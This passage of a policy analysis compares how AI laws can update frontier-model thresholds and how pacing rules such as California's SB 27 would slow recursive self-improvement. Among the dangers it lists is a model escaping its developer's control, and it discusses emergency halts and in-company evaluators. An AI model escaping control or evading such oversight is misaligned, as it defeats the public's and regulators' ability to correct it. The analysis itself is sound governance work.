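Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the European Commission to change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers granted in the original law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission can therefore raise or lower the threshold within months of deciding to do so.

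The article sets no deadline for that decision, so a Commission that wanted to avoid an argument could leave the number unchanged. This would matter less than in California, because the Commission can also exempt individual models above the number or include individual models below it.

The Commission cannot change the Act's focus from models to companies. Winter and Bullock think the focus on models has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one. Companies can use the Commission's one-third guideline to decide, but officials need such a rule only because the Act regulates models.

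### California lets an agency give advice

California's legislators addressed the fear of agency overreach by providing for yearly advice on updating the law instead of giving the Attorney General the power to update it.

The criteria posted by the California Department of Technology also favor small changes. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. A capability trigger makes that hard to know in advance, so the department is more likely to recommend a new number than a new kind of trigger. It must also align with any definition in federal law as far as the act's purposes allow, so a weak federal definition could weaken California's too.

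The public comment period closed on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. The department can still consider the attack, but researchers and companies had to comment without knowing about it.

If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By Ho's best guess, the new threshold would be out of date by a factor of ten by then.

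### Federal agencies can write rules, slowly

The House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce real power over the thresholds. The July text sensibly aims to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. But a power only to raise the thresholds cannot bring newly dangerous developers under the law. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes the same criticism and predicts that the new office will be unprepared and underpowered.

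The bill makes it easier to update developers' duties than to change which developers it covers. The Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten them. The licensed private verifiers that check the largest developers would also do some of the updating. To get a license, a verifier would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if those methods became obsolete. This could be faster than changing a regulation if officials can recognize when methods are obsolete.

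Changing a federal regulation usually means publishing a proposal, taking comments, answering them and publishing a final rule. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says this takes from several months to several years, and White House review of significant rules typically adds several more months. The FRONTIER Act would then require at least another 180 days before a new threshold applied. If writing and reviewing the rule took nine months, the new threshold would take effect about 15 months after the Under Secretary began work on it. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about seven times larger by then.

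Agencies can skip some steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting chip sales to China. Congress can also write shorter deadlines into a statute, though the public would then have less time to point out mistakes.

Updating a threshold quickly doesn't help if the measure itself stops working. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Training compute could also become obsolete as a measure if most of a model's ability came from the computing it does while answering. An official with the authority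 only to replace 10^26 with a larger number couldn't fix that problem.

### Courts limit what agencies can decide

Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, and follow the agency only if its reasoning persuades them.

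The Institute for Law & AI paper illustrates the change with small electric motors. In 2010 the Energy Department defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a judge would choose the better of the two readings. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without clearly letting an agency define the term, each new threshold could lead to the same kind of lawsuit, and the agency might avoid updating the definition for fear of losing.

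Congress can mostly prevent this by expressly telling an agency to define the term. The *major questions doctrine* is harder to avoid through drafting. It requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* in 2022, when it rejected a rule on power plants' carbon emissions.

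Suppose Congress requires licenses for frontier models and lets the Commerce Department define those models by "technical conditions". For ten years the department uses a compute threshold. Then someone builds a very capable kind of AI with little compute, and the department adds a capability test to cover it. A court could strike down the test on the grounds that Congress never clearly authorized licensing for this large new part of the economy, even though this is exactly the kind of change the department needed flexibility to handle.

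A purpose clause could help. Arnold and Bernardo suggest one that limits future updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. They propose this mainly to reassure people who fear overreach, but it would also give a court evidence that Congress expected the definition to move beyond compute. Congress could go further and explicitly allow the agency to use capability tests. These doctrines restrict federal agencies, so they do not directly limit what California or New York lets its own agencies do.

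### Definitions that move by themselves

If a law defines frontier AI relative to the current state of the art, the models it covers change without anyone amending it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition based on outperforming every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

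In effect, last year's best score becomes this year's threshold. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If the best model now scored 160, the threshold would be 146, and models scoring 158, 152 and 147 would also exceed it. If progress had slowed to 2 points a year, the threshold would be 158, and only the top two models would meet it. Brundage and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the pace of progress a weakness. It may sometimes be useful, though, because a small company that can beat last year's best model when progress is rapid probably deserves some attention.

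Their definition would cause more serious problems in a statute. A company cannot know before training whether the law will apply, since that depends partly on how well its rivals' models perform. Somebody also has to choose the benchmarks, and that choice can determine who has legal duties. A specialized biology model might be dangerous but score badly on general tests, so Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate triggers for particular risks.

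A law could instead define frontier models as those that officials do not yet understand. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States, and the Toxic Substances Control Act treats any chemical not on it as new. A similar AI law would cover unfamiliar models and stop covering them once regulators knew their abilities and risks. This approach addresses the worry about surprises very well. But somebody has to decide when officials know enough, and a well-understood model can still help a criminal.

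A compute threshold can also be relative. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would cover models trained each quarter with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run at the start of that quarter. This gives developers a number they can plan around, at least for short projects, but the rule still has the other weaknesses of a compute threshold.

### Three lines over three years

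Kumar and Manning's forecast can be used to compare a fixed threshold of 10^26, a threshold that officials revise yearly, and a relative threshold of a tenth of the largest training run. The revised threshold starts at 10^26 in 2026 and changes once, at the start of 2027. It has two rows because officials could reasonably raise it to follow the largest models or lower it to follow abilities that now take less compute.

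| Line | New models covered in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Revised: raised to 10^27 from 2027 | 17 | 8 | 17 |
| Revised: lowered to 10^25 from 2027 | 17 | 40 | 48 |
| Relative: a tenth of the largest run | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The first three rows are rough because they are differences between the forecast's middle estimates of the yearly totals. The forecast dates from April 2025 and may be too high. It predicted 7 models above 10^26 by the end of 2025, with a range of 3 to 11, but CSIS could list three in May 2026. The relative line may also be less steady than it looks, since the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest varied between 7 and 19 a year from 2020 to 2023.

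Under the fixed line, the number of new models that a regulator's limited staff must check doubles in two years. The relative line keeps that number about level, and the raised line reduces it for a year before it grows again.

A line that rises over time can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 operations in 2026, and that this figure grows fivefold a year. A company releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, and every line covers it. By 2027 the relative line has risen to 5 × 10^26. If the law applies new lines to old models, neither the relative line nor the raised line still covers this model, although it is as dangerous as it was the year before.

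In 2028, a small company might release a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, this model could do about as much as a 2026 model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which the law would have covered. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the small company's model would outperform the largest model of 2026. The law would cover it only if the compute threshold had been lowered since 2026.

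So the relative line holds the workload steady and the lowered line keeps covering the same abilities, but no single line does both. A legislature that wants both could impose expensive duties, such as outside audits, above the relative line and require a short set of tests above the lowered one. The FRONTIER Act's July text allows only the raised line, which does worst on these two models.

### Expiry dates and dormant duties

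An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a rule, but its effect depends on what the rule does. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on the House draft that would have barred certain state AI laws for three years. If Congress then did nothing, the states would get their power back. If a federal safety duty expired in the same way, the public would lose the protection even if no one had decided it was useless.

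Congress often fails to act, and by Winter and Bullock's count it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Expiry dates are therefore safest on measures that would do damage if they outlasted their purpose, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. For an ordinary reporting duty, a compulsory review is probably better than automatic repeal.

A dormant duty does not apply until a stated event occurs. The FRONTIER Act uses a simple version, in which a company's heavier duties start only after it meets the revenue and spending tests. Accountants can determine when that happens, even if they disagree about some of the spending.

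If-then commitments depend on events that are much harder to establish, such as a model becoming able to guide a novice through making a weapon. The developer usually has the best evidence, but also a reason to find that the event has not happened. A statute should therefore name an official to make the finding, give that official access to the developer's tests, and set a deadline for the decision. Otherwise the duty could fail to take effect during the emergency it was written for.

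### Does "Radical Optionality" escape the dilemma?

Winter and Bullock propose that the government avoid heavy rules for now while building its ability to act well later. They reason that transformative AI might arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what form it will take. They also argue that a powerful technology with military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that agencies take years to build.

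Their program includes confidential reports to a federal agency, public transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better security for model weights. They also want governments to hire more experts than they need now, perhaps with a reserve of industry specialists for emergencies. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They argue that the federal reporting rule proposed under Biden would have meant about five companies sending an email every few months.

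Some of this already has support in Congress. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, would have formally established CAISI and given it funding and special hiring powers. Britain has given its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart has received, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. They want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation. That goes too far, since there are only so many qualified people to hire, but the United States does not seem close to wasting money.

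They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to support their caution about heavy rules. The act tried to anticipate problems with home taping but became mostly obsolete when people began using personal computers for music. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet holds up better, though Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a warning about acting too late.

The proposal would shorten a government's response, but by less than it first appears, because Congress would still need time to pass a law. Suppose officials need six months to recognize a new danger, Congress needs 18 months to pass a law, and a new agency needs two years to hire and train its staff, for a total of four years. If trained staff already receive regular reports, they might recognize the danger in one month and start work as soon as the law passes. The response would then take 19 months, including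 the 18 Congress needs to pass the law.

Only a power granted in advance can remove most of that remaining delay. Winter and Bullock favor flexible definitions and conditional rules, but they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government was abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company. This is a strong reason for caution, but after *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia*, an agency cannot rely on vague authority for a major intervention. Congress has to either decide now how much power to grant, with the same poor information that made heavy rules unattractive, or accept that it will have to act quickly later.

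The later decision may also be hard. The plan is to regulate once the need is clear, but Karnofsky expects a long grey zone in which it would not be. Better reports and more experts would shorten that period but not eliminate it, so someone would still have to choose between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting for more.

So "Radical Optionality" postpones the dilemma until the decision has to be made. That is still an improvement, because the people deciding would know more by then, and an unnecessary reporting duty is much easier to undo than an unnecessary ban. It would be better still if the law also specified what happens if they fail to decide. SB 1047 did this for its threshold by keeping the old definition in force until the agency adopted a new one. A frontier law could do the same for a serious danger by having stricter security rules start on a set date unless an official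 finds that they are not yet needed and publicly explains why.

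## Should the law limit how fast AI capabilities grow?

Trained officials and flexible definitions help a government react to a dangerous model but don't give it more time before the next one arrives. Several bills from late 2026 would try to gain that time with pacing rules, which are legal limits on how fast AI capabilities, or the inputs that produce them, may grow. The bills' supporters mostly worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human help.

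### Why regulate the making of the next model?

Most frontier laws attach duties to a model that a company has built or is about to release. This approach requires officials to have months to study each model before a better one replaces it. They may not have that time if an AI system designs and runs the experiments for its successor, and the successor does the same work faster. The fourth model in the series could be far more dangerous than anything officials have tested, and the company might not have released the first three. Testing one model also reveals little about the models it will help to build.

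Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The ban targets the end point of capability growth, so it depends on a definition of superintelligence. Other legislators would stop the growth itself. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. AI already does some AI research, so a moratorium like that would have to define how much of it to allow.

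California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, mostly avoids both definitions. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on the same day, and its sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. SB 27 would limit how much of its computing power a company can use for research, whether people or machines do the research.

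### How much AI research does AI already do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. The company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

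The 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. People tend to hand over work that they expect an agent to finish. But the figure could understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder work in October than in March. Completing a task of a few hours is also very different from deciding which of ten ideas deserves six months of computing.

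The work that agents can't do also limits how much they speed up research overall. If agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly, and the other 54 percent took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. That would be an important speedup, but not a runaway one. Experiments also need chips, and a better idea doesn't cut a three-month training run to a week.

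Cotra and Denain measured a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, but this is weaker evidence, because larger training runs could have caused it as easily as AI doing more of the research.

AI is speeding up parts of AI research, and the share it can do is rising quickly, but nobody has shown that the process can run without people. Some people close to the work expect that soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). In *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, one author's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, and the others' are later that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. These dates could be wrong by years, but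 they explain why the bills' supporters care so much about when the rules would start.

### Four texts with different standards of proof

Two federal bills, one state bill and a company's leaked draft show the range of options.

| Text | Who or what it covers | Main power | What has to be shown | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Companies developing frontier models | Limit growth in capabilities or inputs; require human oversight; block a release; order an emergency halt | To block a release, that the model seems unacceptably dangerous; for an emergency halt, a serious and immediate danger | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
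| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Refuse approval for a release | The developer needs approval first, so the model stays unreleased until it gets it | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| California SB 27 | Developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in 12 months and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | Cap the share of compute used for research; delay research use of new models | Nothing about a particular model, because the limits apply automatically | 1 April 2027; wider state powers from July 2027 |
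| Anthropic's draft | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Ask a federal court to block a model | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Leaked 16 October 2026 |

The standard of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, which Karnofsky expects to be common. Suppose evaluators think a model might help someone build a biological weapon but can't demonstrate it. Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the model without approval, so doubt could keep it off the market. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose in court and the release would go ahead. SB 27 would not require anyone to settle the question, but its cap and delay would not stop the release.

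Anthropic's draft is the hardest of the four for a government to use. It covers only danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its own case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not suspending the model.

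The requirement of imminent danger is especially unsuited to recursive self-improvement, because each model in a series might pose no imminent danger itself and still help build one that does. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated research, and considers these an improvement on the FRONTIER Act. But the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law if those provisions went out of date.

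Anthropic defends the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it has promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. A high standard of proof also makes it harder for officials to stop a product on suspicion for political reasons, and Anthropic had already been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. The risk of political abuse is a good reason to involve a court, but it doesn't explain why the court should weigh only the harm of acting.

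Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden on the developer. In September, before introducing the bill, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the companies should not be left to regulate themselves (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). But an approval rule for releases does not by itself slow research. A company could keep a model unreleased, use it to build a better one, and apply for approval only when it had a product to sell.

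The SAFE AI Act draft addresses that gap by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Hashim and colleagues note that the other two federal bills rely on private verifiers instead. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its three sponsors, describes the emergency power as a targeted one (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

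Its weak point is the 18-month wait. Even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, its pacing rules would start after every date in the forecasts above.

SB 27 has the opposite problem because the legislature would have less than three months to pass a very ambitious bill before its first duties began. California's session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Ordinary California acts take effect the following January, so SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

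### Should the limit apply to capabilities or to inputs?

The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI limit either the growth in capabilities or the inputs to development, and the two limits would work very differently.

A limit on capabilities targets the danger directly. Suppose CAISI allowed scores on Epoch AI's index to rise by 8 points a year, instead of the recent 14, and a company's best model scored 160 in January. Its July model could then score no more than 164. But the company would learn the score only after training, when it might already have a model that scored 170. The rule would have to specify whether the company must delete the model, store it securely until the limit reaches 170, or just not use it. A company's models could also get much better at biology while their average score hardly changed.

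Officials would need better tests too. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of another federal proposal, warns that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist and predicts that building the whole testing system will take several years.

Like a compute threshold, a limit on inputs is something companies can plan for, but it becomes less effective as methods improve. A regulator would probably do best to limit inputs first, use capability tests to check whether the limit is working, and adjust it if it isn't.

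### The arithmetic of a compute cap

SB 27 would limit an input to AI development by capping the percentage of its compute that a covered developer could use for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 of them for research, and the legislature sets the cap at 40 percent.

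| Situation | Total compute | Research share | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| The cap begins | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Total compute doubles under the cap | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Total compute doubles without a cap | 200 | 60% | 120 |

The cap first cuts research compute by a third. Once the company has doubled its total compute, it has a third more research compute than before the cap, but still a third less than it would have without one.

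A fixed percentage cap therefore delays the growth of research compute without slowing its rate. If this company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Kumar and Manning expected for AI as a whole, its research compute would return to 60 units in about three and a half months and would stay about that far behind where it would have been without the cap. A full year's delay at that growth rate would require a cap of 15 percent. To hold research compute at 40 units, regulators would have to halve the cap every six months, from 40 percent to 20 and then to 10.

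Under a California bill, the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust caps on computing power for self-improving AI every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The office might therefore have the power to lower the caps. If it didn't keep lowering them, they would soon allow more research than the companies were doing when the legislature passed the bill.

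The arithmetic is only a rough guide to progress. Slower research this year means worse methods next year, so the delay in capabilities could be longer than the delay in compute. But the company can sell the compute it no longer uses for research and spend the income on more chips. It might buy chips to serve customers mainly because each one increases the amount of research it is allowed to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but notes that the pseudonymous commentator Roon has mixed feelings about it because of these proportional caps. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute, or on its yearly growth, would not reward a company for buying chips.

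Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors. They hope the bill might gain a year or so, which they call quite optimistic. They would use the time for safety research and for federal and international agreements. Without such work, a delay would only postpone the danger.

### A waiting period for new models

SB 27's second pacing rule would make a developer wait before using a new model to do AI research. During the delay, the developer could train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to substantially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. The delay would run from the last change to the model's weights, so further training would restart it. The bill leaves the length of this delay blank too.

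This rule has the most effect when recursive self-improvement is fastest. In a simplified example, each model builds its successor without help from any other model. If this takes one month, a company can produce 12 generations in a year. With a three-month wait, each generation takes four months, and the company can produce only three. But if building a successor takes nine months, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 12 months, an increase of only a third. In reality, researchers would keep working with older models, so the rule would slow them less than this.

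The waiting period therefore works a little like an if-then commitment. It burdens companies relatively little if people continue to do most AI research, but slows research a lot if it becomes automated, without any official having to declare that self-improvement has begun. That makes it a better choice than the cap for people who are unsure how soon automated research will arrive. It also gives evaluators time to study each model before it helps develop the next one.

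However, the rule needs a clear definition of research use. A programmer might ask a new model to fix both an ordinary billing program and a tool that processes training data. Lifland and colleagues like the bill's definition but think it is somewhat vague, which might make it hard to enforce.

### Could anyone check?

SB 27 would require covered developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, doing research and serving customers. The reports would also describe what the developers' models can do and include surveys of employees about how much AI speeds up their work. But independent verification would not have to begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no power to audit the companies until then.

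A company could get around the cap without lying outright. In the example above, it could do 45 units of research and label 5 of them as safety testing. Much real work fits both labels, since finding a flaw in a model is often the first step in improving it. The bill also counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a company with several kinds of chip could run its research on the chips that do the most useful work per counted operation.

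Still, large violations would be hard to hide. Hundreds of employees would know if a company was using 80 percent of its compute for research while reporting 40. The fine could be as high as $1 million a day for each violation or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, though the bill leaves that percentage blank as well. The rule is probably enforceable against large violations but not against a shift of a few percentage points. The legislature could improve it by starting verification on the same day as the cap. AB 1, a companion bill that would toughen SB 53, would put evaluators inside frontier companies, and they could check the figures.

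### Smaller models and outside companies

Lifland and colleagues mainly object that the cap and the delay cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They expect a company to do its research with smaller models, and think a newly trained small model could already outperform the older, larger models the company could use under a delay of several months.

That may be too pessimistic about the delay. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year means the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold in six months. A new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would then match a six-month-old model trained with about 3 × 10^25. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used more than ten times as much as that. To catch up, a small model would need much faster progress or would have to learn from a large model's answers. But it might not have to catch up in everything, since a model good only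 at running experiments would still be useful.

The exemption for small models is a bigger problem for the cap. Researchers often try ideas on small models before using them in a large one, so a cap that left out this work could miss much of the research that improves training methods. A company might also do enough of its research on small models to stay below the $1 billion test, which counts only spending on models above the compute threshold. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. A reasonable revision would count models of any size that an already covered company uses for frontier research. The spending test would still exempt small companies.

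Developers could also get around the rules through outside companies. A startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without delay, and its work would not count toward the developer's cap. If the developer then bought the results, the rule would achieve little. Legislators could treat research that a covered company pays for or receives as the company's own. But informal exchanges of ideas would be hard to police, and trying to stop them could restrict ordinary scientific publication.

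### Open weights and foreign rivals

A cap on the research share would restrict developers of open-weight models more than others. Other people can run these models on their own computers, so the developer may need little compute to serve customers. Suppose it uses 90 of its 100 units of compute for research. A 40 percent cap would cut its research compute by 56 percent, while its rival with a large chatbot business would lose only a third. A new laboratory that had not started selling anything would have the same problem. This is another reason to prefer a limit on the growth of research compute, which would not depend on how many customers a company has.

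Open weights also weaken the waiting period, because anyone who downloads a model can use it for research right away. Most of these people could not run experiments on the scale of a leading developer, so the immediate effect might be small. But a foreign company with its own data centers could run them, and California would have little influence over that company if it did not do business in the state.

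Opponents can therefore argue that pacing rules would give China the lead. If rivals can match the best models within months, as supporters of waiting argue, American companies would lose much of their advantage in a delay of three or four months. They might keep some of it, because foreign developers learn from American models and methods and would therefore slow down somewhat too. But those developers would still narrow the gap, and the objection grows stronger with longer delays. A short waiting period could make sense for the United States alone, but a long halt to research would need something like the verified agreement with China that Scher and colleagues propose.

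California also has less power than Congress to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. A company could move its research to another state, and courts might have to decide how far California's rules would still apply to it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that the federal draft, which would suspend state laws on model development, could conflict with California's proposals.

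### Who should control the speed limit?

Pacing rules give whoever sets them unusual power over an industry. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit AI progress in other ways or require companies to use a minimum amount of compute for safety. Mowshowitz reads the bill as potentially allowing absolute limits on capabilities. The office, which usually responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, would decide every few months how quickly several of the world's most valuable companies could improve their main product.

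The regulator could easily set the limits too low, which could delay useful medical and scientific work along with dangerous research, or too high, in which case the reports would cost money and change nothing. The companies would lobby it constantly. Mowshowitz would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk of bad regulation is worth taking because self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects self-improvement in ten years could accept the rest of his argument and still oppose the bill.

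Mowshowitz responds to the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that these bills would put the largest companies at a disadvantage, because they would restrict only those companies. He is right about SB 27, since a smaller competitor could use all its compute for research until it met the bill's spending test. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly supported the bills, but they were not speaking for their companies.

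The legislature could limit the office's discretion and still give it more power than the Commerce Department would have under Anthropic's draft. The legislature could set the first cap and the length of the waiting period, and let the office change them only within a stated range. The office could publish its reasons for each change, and companies could appeal to a court that had to weigh the harm of too little caution as well as too much. More drastic orders could expire after a few months, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would.
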